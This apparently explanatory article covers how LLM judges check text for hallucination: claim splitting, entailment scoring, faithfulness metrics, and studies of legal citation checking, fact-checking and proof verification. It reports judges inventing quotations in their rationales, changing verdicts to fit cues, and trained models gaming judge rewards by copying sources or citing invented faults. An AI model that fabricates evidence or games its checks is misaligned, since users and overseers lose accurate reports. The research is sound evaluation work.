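# When AI judges hallucinate: invented evidence, entailment errors and fabrications rated as faithful

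## How a model judges whether a text is hallucinated

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write things that have no basis in the documents they should be working from. Researchers call this hallucination. A summary of a medical trial may contain a result that the trial never reported, or a customer-service chatbot may promise a refund that the company's policy does not offer. A person can find such errors by checking the text against the document, but this is slow and expensive, so developers now give much of the work to another model, called a judge. The document it checks against is called the source. Some judges are general-purpose LLMs that follow written instructions, while others are much smaller classifiers trained for this one task.

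*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) surveys automatic methods for detecting hallucinated text in summarization, question answering and translation. LLM judges commonly agreed best with human readers. The older methods are easy to improve on, though, because many of them count the words that two texts share, and a summary can share nearly every word with its source and still reverse its meaning. Unlike a word count, an LLM judge can itself hallucinate. It can invent evidence for its verdict, misread what the source implies, or give a fabrication a high score.

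### One judgment, step by step

The judge model receives the source and the text to check, often with the question that the text answers. The simplest design puts all of this in a single prompt. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) includes such a prompt. The judge reads an article, a question and an answer, reasons step by step, and gives a verdict of hallucination or no hallucination. An answer passes if the article states its contents or if they follow directly from the article. Anything "beyond reasonable inference" counts as hallucinated, and the judge must decide what is reasonable.

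Many systems first split the text into claims, single statements that the source either supports or does not. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, walk through an example. Their detector checks answers from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a set-up in which a system fetches documents and an LLM then answers from them. The source in the example is a short policy on a free trial. The trial lasts 14 days. Users on the trial may request one extension of seven days, but only if they are new, and only after the company has verified their identity. The answer under test contains five claims:

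- the policy applies to all users;
- verification is not required;
- the trial lasts 14 days;
- verified new users can get a one-time extension of seven days;
- the trial includes priority email support.

An LLM splits the text into claims. It has to keep negations, quantities, dates and hedges, because losing one changes the claim. It isn't shown the source, since seeing it might shift the wording of the claims towards what the source supports. This step seems fairly reliable. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one that misstated the original response, plus three claims that the LLM had failed to extract. The sample covered only 15 responses, though, and another 13 claims made no sense on their own. Such claims can cause errors later. If a claim refers to "she"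 without identifying the person, the judge may compare it with the wrong passage and mistakenly find a contradiction.

The judge then tests each claim for entailment. A source entails a claim when a reader who accepts the source must also accept the claim. Most LLM judges work this way, according to Malin and colleagues, and they usually label each claim as entailed, contradicted or neutral. A claim is neutral when the source neither entails nor contradicts it. In the free-trial answer, the source contradicts the claims about all users and about verification, and entails the claims about the 14 days and the extension. The claim about email support is neutral because the source doesn't mention it.

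*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) splits the source into pieces of several sizes and uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that each piece entails the claim and the probability that it contradicts it. The claim's score is the highest entailment probability across all pieces minus the highest contradiction probability. A score near 1 means strong support with almost no contradiction, and a negative score means the contradicting evidence is stronger. Claims that the source doesn't address score near zero.

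Splitting a long source helps the judge find details, but it can also separate evidence that belongs together. The claim about the extension depends on three sentences of the policy. Yu and colleagues' judge looked at two neighboring sentences at a time and labeled the claim unsupported each time, because no pair was enough. A second pass over the whole source corrected the label. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that groups can run on their own machines. Its judge compares each claim with one passage at a time and has no second pass, so a correct claim that depends on two passages together gets no credit.

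The judge always returns a verdict. Often it also returns a rationale, which is its written explanation, and sometimes a confidence or a rating, for instance from 1 to 5. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, tried several formats for a Google benchmark. In one of them, the judge returns a label, a short rationale and an excerpt from the source for each sentence. The example in their prompt uses a source about red apples and yellow bananas. "Bananas are green" is labeled "contradictory" and gets the excerpt about yellow bananas, while "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is labeled "unsupported" and gets no excerpt.

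Keeping the excerpt apart from the rationale is useful because anyone can search the source for an excerpt, while a rationale is harder to check. The rationale is generated text and may not describe how the judge reached its verdict. *FaithLens* (2025), which presents a detector that explains its verdicts, grades each explanation by giving it to a second model as help in judging the same claim.

### The faithfulness score

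A text is faithful to the extent that the source supports it. The usual score is a simple fraction, which Ragas' *Faithfulness* page, part of the documentation of a widely used evaluation toolkit, gives as:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

The free-trial answer has two supported claims out of five, so it scores 2/5, or 0.4. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives the same formula. Some products reverse the scale. Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations* documentation puts the number of contradicting statements in the numerator, so a lower score is better.

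*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) writes the fraction as a formula, with a yes-or-no function for whether each claim is "supported". The judge supplies the function's value, and the formula doesn't check it. If the judge wrongly accepts the claim about email support, the score rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and a reader can't detect the error from the score alone.

A fraction also treats all claims alike, so an answer with 19 supported claims and one invented drug dose scores 0.95. Many systems therefore fail the whole text if a single claim fails. Yu and colleagues do this, as do Chen and colleagues, who give an answer the strictest label any of its sentences received. Oukelmoun and colleagues average their claim scores but set the result to the worst possible value if any claim scores zero or below. They designed this rule for audits, where they consider a missed hallucination worse than a false alarm.

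### Faithful and factual

A text is faithful if its source supports it, and factual if it is true in the world. Faithful texts are usually factual, and vice versa, when the source is accurate and complete, but a text can be either one without the other.

Chen and colleagues' guidelines for human annotators give an example of a claim that is true but not supported by the source article. An answer about the film *Toy Story 5* correctly calls Pete Docter the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar, but the article names him without giving that title. The correct label is "not mentioned", and the sentence counts as unfaithful.

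A supported claim can still be false. Suppose the company in the free-trial example cut its trial to seven days but forgot to update the policy page. An answer that gives the length as 14 days would then be wrong but still faithful to the page, so a judge model would be correct to pass it.

Yu and colleagues give a practical reason for judging a text only against its source. Subscription terms differ between plans and change over time, so the company's own documents are a better authority than a model's memory. An auditor can also check every verdict by reading only the source. However, a good score doesn't guarantee that a text is true, and Oukelmoun and colleagues warn that users who forget this may get a false sense of security.

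In practice, judges do not always rely on the source alone. Cherif's judge checks claims against the context "and general knowledge", so it could well accept Docter's job title. Even strict instructions can still allow some outside knowledge. Jacovi and colleagues' prompt rules out world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial", and Chen and colleagues let annotators look up general terms but not particular people, dates or events.

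Some evidence suggests that judges can ignore whether a claim is true when a task requires it. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models turned factual, fictional or deliberately false structured data into sentences. An LLM judge then rated the faithfulness of each output from 1 to 5, without being told which kind of data it had. Outputs from false data scored on average only 0.049 points below outputs from true data. With a different judge, the gap was 0.177. Some of that gap may exist because the models made more real mistakes when the data clashed with what they had learned.

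### Four outcomes

A verdict on a claim can turn out in four ways.

| | Judge flags the claim | Judge passes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is hallucinated** | Correct detection | False acceptance |
| **Claim is faithful** | False alarm | Correct pass |

Recall is the share of hallucinated claims that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of faithful claims that it flags. If a batch of 100 claims contains 10 hallucinated ones, and a judge flags 6 of those along with 9 of the 90 faithful claims, its recall is 60% and its false alarm rate is 10%. Only 6 of its 15 flags are correct, a precision of 40%, so a person who checks the flagged claims will find that most are faithful.

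Plain accuracy is a poor guide here. This judge is right on 87 claims out of 100, while a judge that passes every claim is right on 90. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on hallucinated claims with the accuracy on faithful ones. This judge scores (60% + 90%) ÷ 2, or 75%, while the one that passes everything scores 50%, the same as guessing. Jacovi and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, passed almost everything when given one particular prompt. It was 83.7% accurate but accepted 98.4% of the inaccurate responses, which works out to a balanced accuracy of about 50%.

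Papers define "positive" differently, which can mislead readers who compare them. Jacovi and colleagues use it for an accurate response, so their false positive is an inaccurate response that the judge accepts. Oukelmoun and colleagues use it for a hallucinated response, so their false positive is an accurate response that the judge flags as hallucinated.

If one failed claim fails the whole text, longer faithful texts are more likely to be failed by mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of faithful claims, independently of one another, would fail about 64% of entirely faithful texts with 20 claims each. A judge's score also depends on how the claims were labelled. When Yu and colleagues re-annotated a standard benchmark, they found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original labels contained. Under the original labels, each additional case that a judge caught would have counted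 as a false alarm.

### Three ways to pass the same claim

In a hypothetical example, a source reports that hospital readmissions fell from 18% to 15% in a drug trial, but that the difference was not statistically significant. A summary of the source states that the drug significantly reduced readmissions.

The claim is hallucinated, but three judges pass it. In a trial report, "significantly" normally means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, and the source explicitly rules that out. The claim would still fail if the word were read in its everyday sense of "by a lot", because it attributes to the drug a fall that may have been due to chance.

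The first judge writes that the claim is supported because the source contains the sentence "The reduction in readmissions was statistically significant (p = 0.03)." The judge invented this sentence, and a text search would quickly show that it isn't in the source.

The second judge correctly quotes the source's finding that readmissions fell from 18% to 15%, but concludes from it that the drug significantly reduced them. A text search finds nothing wrong, since both figures are in the source. The judge has made an entailment error by treating "fell" as if it meant "significantly reduced".

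The third judge rates the claim 5 out of 5 for faithfulness and gives no reason. It may have invented a sentence, misread one, or never compared the two texts. If the system sends only low-rated claims to a human reviewer, nobody will review this one. Whether such ratings deserve trust depends on the judge's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

All three failures appear in a results table as false acceptances, so a recall figure cannot show which failure caused each one. The failures can also occur together, as when a judge invents a sentence and then gives the claim the highest score based on it.

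### Where the verdicts go

The damage from a false acceptance depends on how the verdict is used. In a benchmark, a false acceptance raises the score of the model under test. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, to decide whether each response is fully grounded in its document, and averages the two resulting scores. If judges are too lenient, the scores are too high, but the ranking may still be correct as long as they are equally lenient towards every model.

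In a live application, a judge may screen answers before users see them. If it wrongly accepts a hallucinated answer, the user receives that answer even though it was checked. Other applications use the judge only for monitoring, which is the purpose for which Datadog offers the claim-by-claim check. In that case, a false acceptance means the operator's records show no problem.

A judge's mistake can spread furthest during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a judge scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge wrongly accepts an answer, the model therefore learns to repeat whatever got past the judge. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls such errors "attractors", meaning that the model passes the check more and more often without getting more answers right. The paper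 proposes learning from the judge's rejections and no longer treating its approvals as proof of quality.

Rewarding a model with a judge's verdicts can make its output less useful, even when the verdicts are correct. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a small classifier scored a model's reasoning sentence by sentence, which encouraged steps that were correct but added no information. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used the share of supported sentences as the reward for a 9-billion-parameter model. The score rose from 87.1 to 98.9, but the model had learned to copy from the source. Its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of expected short answers they contained fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

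## Judges that cite support the source does not contain

Showing that an AI judge has invented evidence requires a source with clear limits, so that anyone can confirm the evidence isn't there. Legal citations provide one because lawyers often name the exact page of the earlier case they rely on, and that page either supports their statement or does not. Courts also have a practical interest in checking citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case, a federal judge in New York penalized two lawyers whose brief cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. A database search can show that a case doesn't exist, but not whether a real case held what the brief attributes to it.

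Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether LLM judges notice when a real case fails to support the statement that cites it. The study covers thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in fourteen configurations, since Verma ran GPT-5.4 both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers.

### Right case, wrong page

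The test starts from real citations in two public collections, one of US court opinions and one of briefs, the documents lawyers file to argue a case. Verma kept only citations that directly back a legal statement, leaving out those that record a case's history or add background. The AI judge receives a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited case, or only the cited page if the citation names one. It answers yes or no to whether the citation supports the statement, then gives a rationale.

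To produce bad citations, Verma altered valid ones in one of three ways:

- replacing the case with one from an unrelated document;
- replacing it with another case that the same document cites nearby;
- keeping the case but changing the page number.

Wrong pages are the hardest to detect. They usually concern the same dispute, and often the same statute, so a judge that checks only for a matching topic will accept them. Nearby cases can also look plausible, but Verma could test them only on court opinions because the collection of briefs lacks the preceding paragraphs.

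An altered citation can still be valid if the new page happens to support the statement too. Three legal analysts therefore labeled 23 citations from each collection without seeing the intended labels. On average, they agreed with those labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. When a judge correctly accepts an altered citation that is still valid, this counts as a missed error, so true recall may be somewhat higher than the figures below.

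| Judge | Opinions: recall, different case | Opinions: recall, nearby case | Opinions: recall, wrong page | Opinions: false alarms | Briefs: recall, wrong page | Briefs: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6% | 90.2% | 48.5% | 15.6% | 64.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
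| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

All fourteen configurations caught at least 93% of the citations to an unrelated case. For citations to the wrong page, recall fell to 36.5–60.6% for opinions and 51.5–82.7% for briefs. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower statements, so that a wrong page clashes with them more clearly, but did not test this. The figures for briefs rest on fewer examples, since only 145 of the citations retained from briefs include a page number.

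GPT-4o had the highest recall on wrong pages in opinions, but it flagged about a third of the valid citations, and half of those in briefs. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely raised a false alarm but missed most of the wrong pages in opinions. Newer or more capable models did not always do better. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5, and Opus 4.6 had lower recall on wrong pages than either of the two smaller Claude models in the study.

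Extended reasoning gave a clearer improvement, raising GPT-5.4's recall on wrong pages by 11.3 percentage points for opinions and 18 points for briefs, while false alarms fell slightly. The model still missed about 40% of the wrong pages in opinions.

### Words that are not on the page

To find out why judges accept wrong pages, Verma examined rationales that GPT-5 wrote for citations it should have rejected. One concerns the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a rule of US securities law under which clear warnings in an investment document can keep its optimistic statements from counting as misleading. The passage under test quotes a court's view that the doctrine "merely reflects the unremarkable proposition that statements must be analyzed in context". It cites a case about bonds for a Donald Trump casino, at "7 F.3d 357, 371". This refers to volume 7 of a series of published opinions, where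 the case begins on page 357 and the relevant passage is on page 371.

The correct page was 364. Verma had changed it to 371, which describes competition among Atlantic City casinos and has nothing to do with the doctrine. GPT-5 received only page 371 and accepted the citation. It reasoned that the case "explicitly says" that a court "must consider an alleged misrepresentation within the context in which it was communicated", but the page contains no such sentence.

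It is unclear where GPT-5 got the sentence. The rationale cites "the case", not the page, and Verma reports only that the words are missing from page 371. They could come from elsewhere in the opinion, which the model may have seen in training. For this test, they would still be invented support, because the source GPT-5 had to check doesn't contain them.

In another rationale, GPT-5 more clearly made a false statement about the supplied text, rather than crediting the case in general. The citing passage states that a worker who sues for age discrimination must prove that age was the decisive cause of the employer's action. Verma had again moved the citation to a wrong page of the right case. GPT-5 wrote that the "target content", the prompt's name for the supplied text, "expressly states this holding", and put the holding in quotation marks.

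In roughly two-thirds of the GPT-5 misses on wrong-page citations that Verma examined, the rationale claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it does not. Verma doesn't give the number of misses examined, or report how often GPT-5 invented support in rationales for correct verdicts. Nor does Verma report the share of misses with invented support for the other thirteen configurations.

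GPT-5 missed 44.5% of the wrong-page citations in opinions. If two-thirds of those misses came with invented support, then GPT-5 invented support for about 30% of all wrong-page citations in opinions. For briefs, where it missed 23%, the figure would be about 15%. These rough estimates assume that the misses Verma examined are typical, and they apply to a test in which someone deliberately planted the errors.

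The appendix to Verma's paper gives two reasons to treat the two-thirds figure as approximate. First, the figure counts rationales in which the judge claims the page "directly supports" the statement, and a judge can write that without attributing any particular words to the page. Second, the GPT-5 rationales printed there for five citations vary in the same way. In some, GPT-5 puts words that aren't on the page in quotation marks, while in one it claims only that a passage "emphasizes" a principle that isn't there.

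The prompt may also have encouraged the wording. Its example of a good answer contains a rationale beginning "The cited document explicitly states", so GPT-5 may have picked up the phrase as the expected style. If so, the rationales are no more accurate, but a different prompt might produce fewer of them.

Verma reports another figure that is easy to confuse with a rate of invention. Many of the tested passages contain a quotation. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong-page citation for one of these passages, the quotation was missing from the cited page 92% of the time. These quotations come from the passages GPT-5 was checking, not from its rationales, so the 92% is the share of these errors that a simple text search would have caught.

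A text search that rejects every citation whose quotation is missing from the cited page would reject some valid ones too, as the casino example shows. The passage quotes a different case, *Rubinstein v. Collins*, and mentions the casino case only as one that *Rubinstein* cites. The quoted words therefore need not appear in the casino opinion, even on the correct page.

### Telling the judge to check the page

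Verma then rewrote the prompt to counter these failures. Under the new "page-grounded" version, the judge must look for any quoted words in the supplied text and reject the citation if they are missing. It must decide whether the page supports the particular statement, not just whether it covers the right topic. It may claim that the page "expressly states" something only if those words, or a close paraphrase, are there. Verma also added an example of a judge correctly rejecting a wrong page from the right case.

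Recall on wrong pages rose for every configuration, by 9.7 to 27.8 points on opinions and 6.5 to 35.5 points on briefs. False alarms rose for every configuration too, by 1.0 to 24.7 points. The results for court opinions show how much the exchange varied:

| Judge | Recall on wrong pages, before → after | False alarm rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.5% → 68.8% | 11.6% → 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% |
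| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% |

The instruction to search for quotations doesn't explain the whole gain, because GPT-5's recall improved by 10.5 points even on passages without a quotation, compared with 14.1 points on passages with one. With the original prompt, the model evidently didn't read the page closely enough.

Verma concludes that the new prompt made the models more suspicious of all citations without making them more selective. Gemini 2.5 Flash fits that description, since its false alarms rose more than its recall, but Claude Opus 4.6 does not. Its recall of wrong pages rose by 15 points in opinions and 23.3 points in briefs, while its false alarms rose by less than two points in each. It seems to have become better at telling good citations from bad ones, although it started from the lowest recall of any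 model and still missed almost half of the wrong pages in opinions.

For most of the other models, recall rose by more than the false alarm rate, but whether that is a good exchange depends on how common errors are. Suppose a law firm checks 2,000 citations, of which 100 point to the wrong page. At GPT-5's rates for opinions, the new prompt would raise the number of errors caught from about 56 to 69 and the number of valid citations flagged from about 220 to 321. The firm's lawyers would find about 13 more errors but would have to recheck about 100 more valid citations.

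Verma evaluated the new prompt only by the verdicts it produced. The prompt caught more wrong pages, so fewer false acceptances would have rested on invented rationales, unless these became more common among the remaining misses. The paper doesn't report whether GPT-5 obeyed the instruction not to claim that a page "expressly states" words it doesn't contain.

### Planted errors and real ones

The altered page numbers make a clean test, but Verma does not claim that they resemble the mistakes an LLM makes when it drafts a brief. For example, an LLM might cite the right page but exaggerate the holding. Verma first tried having an LLM rewrite the passages to introduce subtle errors, but the results were unusable because the model often changed text unrelated to the citation.

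Verma also ran a small experiment with errors closer to natural mistakes. Courts often discuss an earlier case to criticize it or explain why it doesn't apply. Verma replaced valid citations with cases that the originally cited opinion had treated this way. GPT-5 flagged 91.2% of the replacements that the opinion had said didn't apply and 73.0% of those it had criticized. Both rates are well above the 55.5% it flagged when the citation pointed to the wrong page of an opinion, although Verma suggests that such replacements may be harder to detect. Each set had only 33 to 37 replacements, too few to settle the question.

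All of these tests give the judge the text it needs, but in practice a judge may have to find the text itself. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tests this situation with 1,300 examples, made up of excerpts from real appeal briefs with errors inserted and case summaries written by LLMs. The judges were agents that could search legal databases and the web over many steps before giving a verdict.

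With these tools, GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations, even though the researchers had changed only a word or two in each. It caught 83.2% of the citations whose content the text misrepresented, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. This last figure is close to GPT-5's 55.5% on opinions in Verma's test, but the causes partly differ. Verma supplied the page, and GPT-5 misjudged it. Public databases often lack usable text or page numbers, and Liu and colleagues found that one or the other was missing from about a fifth of the opinions their agents retrieved. The agents could not check page citations to those opinions.

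When a record is missing, a judge can also treat its own failed search as evidence that the citation is fake. The test included 132 genuine citations that returned nothing in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 more often looked elsewhere, and confirmed 40 of the citations that way.

Across all error types, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but fewer than half of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's agent software Claude Code, caught 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. Liu and colleagues scored which passages the agents flagged, not their explanations, so the study can't show how often the agents invented support.

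### Evidence in fact-checking explanations

Models have more freedom in fact-checking than in citation checking because they usually gather their own evidence from the web, then give a verdict and an explanation citing that evidence. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked people to grade such explanations in *RW-Post*, a benchmark that pairs social-media posts and their images with evidence from articles by the fact-checking site Snopes.

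Three annotators graded explanations for 40 posts without being told which system had produced each explanation. They compared AgentFact, which the researchers built, with an earlier system called LEMMA and with reference explanations drawn from the Snopes articles. Both systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The annotators graded problems in each explanation's use of evidence as none, mild or severe. The researchers converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no annotator found a problem.

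| Explanation | Use of evidence | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reference from Snopes | 1.000 | 0.969 |
| AgentFact | 0.946 | 0.767 |
| LEMMA | 0.796 | 0.445 |

The score for use of evidence covers other faults as well as fabrication, so it doesn't measure how often evidence was invented. A mild grade covers evidence that is partly misused or only weakly relevant, and a severe grade covers evidence that is fabricated or contradicts the conclusion. The scores do limit how many grades could have been severe. A severe grade counts as 0 and a mild one as 0.5, so LEMMA's 0.796 means that at most about 20% of its grades were severe. For AgentFact, the limit is about 5%. If annotators followed the guide and graded every fabrication as severe, the share of explanations with fabricated evidence was probably no higher than these limits, and it may have been much lower.

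Both systems scored worse on reasoning than on their use of evidence. This suggests they drew unsupported conclusions from their evidence more often than they misrepresented it, at least in this small sample.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, a post claimed that a photograph showed 26 corrupt politicians shortly before their execution in China. AgentFact correctly labeled the claim false, but it cited as evidence a page of search results for stock photos of death-row inmates and general background on China's campaign against corruption. Neither source shows what the photograph depicts, though a check that only confirmed the sources exist would miss this. The Snopes fact-checkers had found the original caption, which identifies a 2004 rally in Wenzhou for the sentencing of convicted criminals.

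Judges can also reach a wrong verdict without inventing evidence, by listing the right evidence and then disregarding it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), fact-checking judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. Some claims had seriously conflicting evidence, and the judges were allowed to say so in their verdict. When they chose one side instead, their own lists usually included evidence for the other. The rate was lower for two open-weight models, which anyone can download, at 27 of 58 such verdicts for one and 13 of 37 for the other.

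A hint about the expected verdict can lead a judge to invent evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) ran judges on the same record of an agent's work with and without a cue that favored a particular verdict. In some cases, the judge changed its verdict to match the cue and justified the change with an observation that had never occurred. More often, it stated the correct conclusion in its own words but still gave the verdict the cue favored.

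### Quotations from newer models

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models copy sources much more accurately. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, gave three AI tools the same 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in Europe. For each article, the tools had to supply a quotation, its page number and other details. A script then searched the articles for every quotation.

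Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, supplied 100 quotations, all of which appeared word for word on the page it named. For the other two articles, it reported that the main text didn't mention the term and gave no quotation. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, supplied 101 genuine quotations, three of them with the wrong page number. Google's NotebookLM, which the researchers link to Gemini 3.5, also supplied 101 quotations but altered the wording of seven.

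NotebookLM made a more serious mistake when the researchers asked each tool to write a review of the same articles. It attributed a sentence to a published paper, but the sentence isn't in that paper and came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. Searching the cited paper exposes the error, but a search of the whole web might find the sentence and seem to confirm the quotation.

Accurate quotations did not guarantee accurate judgments. The tools also had to decide whether each article discussed the Spanish plume in substance or only mentioned it in passing. Codex made no quotation errors, but it misclassified 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. NotebookLM misclassified 77% and Claude Code 40%.

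The results don't show that newer judges have stopped inventing support. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked for quotations from articles, and nearly all of the articles contained a suitable one. But when a judge checks a hallucinated claim, the source contains no supporting sentence to copy. Codex's two blank entries are encouraging, but two cases are too few to draw a conclusion.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of quotation, again with models that write answers instead of judging them. Fourteen models answered 222 clinical questions and had to back each claim with a quotation from medical guidelines. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for small formatting differences and marked omissions. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed, compared with 69.0% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A quotation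 that fails isn't always invented, since the model may have changed a few words or named the wrong section.

An LLM judge then decided whether the quotations supported every detail of the claims they accompanied. Both models backed about 98% of their claims with a genuine quotation, but those quotations fully supported only 37.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims, compared with 75.6% of GPT-5.4's. Most of Opus 5's other claims had partial support, because the quotation covered only some of the details. When Zhang and colleagues looked for better quotations in the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read, the share with full support rose to 85.1%. The source therefore did support most of the claims that had fallen short, but the model had quoted too little of it.

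## Invented flaws and reasons written after the verdict

A judge can reach the right verdict for a reason it made up. In the drug trial example, the summary states that the drug significantly reduced readmissions. Suppose a judge flags this claim because "the source reports that readmissions rose". The claim is hallucinated, so the verdict is correct, but the reason is false because the source reports a fall. The verdict still counts as a correct detection in a results table, even though a writer who used the reason to fix the summary would add a new error.

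The wrong verdicts in the legal citation test gave Verma a reason to read the rationales, which is how the invented quotations were found. People have less reason to read a rationale when the verdict is right.

### Full marks for an invented fault

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem at the Chinese company DeepSeek while training a verifier, a model that checks mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Proof checking is related to hallucination checking, but the verifier must decide whether each step follows from the earlier ones rather than whether a source supports the text. It still reports faults in a text it is given, and it can invent those faults just as a judge can invent a quotation.

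The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of any faults, and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs on the same scale, and training rewarded the verifier for matching them:

score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

This formula doesn't depend on the faults the verifier reports. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a case. A verifier that gives it 0.5 but reports a division by zero that isn't there still gets the full reward.

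Shao and colleagues' remedy is meta-verification, a second check of whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. They built it in three steps:

1. Experts read analyses from the first verifier and graded each one 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to reproduce those grades.
3. They trained the verifier again, with the meta-verifier's grade as an extra factor in its reward.

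The new formula is:

reward = format reward × score reward × meta-verifier's grade

The format reward only checks that the response has the required layout. Because the formula multiplies its parts, a zero for any of them wipes out the whole reward. An analysis gets a grade of 0 if all the faults it reports are unfounded, and 0.5 if only some are. For a correctly formatted response about a proof that deserves 0.5, the rewards work out as follows:

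| Verifier's response | Score reward | Meta-verifier's grade | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.5, with the real fault | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0.5, with one real and one invented fault | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score 0.5, with only an invented fault | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score 1, with no faults reported | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row follows from the meta-verifier's instructions, which are to accept an analysis that reports no faults even if the proof has obvious errors. Meta-verification therefore checks only the faults that the verifier reports, and only the score reward penalizes those the verifier misses. When a proof has a minor flaw, the verifier receives a higher reward for overlooking it than for inventing a different one.

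After this training, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out for validation. Its scores stayed as accurate as before, so a test of the scores alone would have shown no improvement. But the meta-verifier that graded the analyses had also supplied the training reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that this particular model grades highly. Shao and colleagues don't report expert grades for the improved analyses.

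They later used the same check to label new proofs. The verifier analyzed each proof several times, and whenever an analysis reported a fault, they ran meta-verification several times and took a vote on whether the fault was real. The procedure relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find. A proof received the lowest score any analysis gave it if enough of the analyses with that score passed the vote. It received a 1 if no analysis found a genuine fault, and the researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figure.

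*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the circular grading by comparing judges' rationales with experts' notes. Its benchmark for verifiers contains 888 proofs written by models, and experts marked where and why each invalid one fails. A judge gets one score for rejecting invalid proofs and a stricter score for rejecting them with a rationale that matches the experts' notes. Another model does the matching, and it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

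| Judge | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a matching rationale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came without a matching rationale. The share was about 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, although it rejected far fewer invalid proofs. A rationale can fail to match because it is incomplete or points to the wrong step, so these figures don't measure how often the judges invented faults.

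Judges can also exaggerate a fault that does exist. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs and was too strict in 94 of those cases, for example by treating a customary omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. A meta-verifier therefore has to check both whether a fault exists and whether it justifies the score.

Rewarding good rationales may improve verdicts too. Kong and colleagues trained one version of a verifier on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and rationales. The second version rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs and the first rejected 67.3%, while both accepted about the same share of valid ones. The test used only 94 proofs, though, so the difference is only a few cases.

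### Requirements that the task never stated

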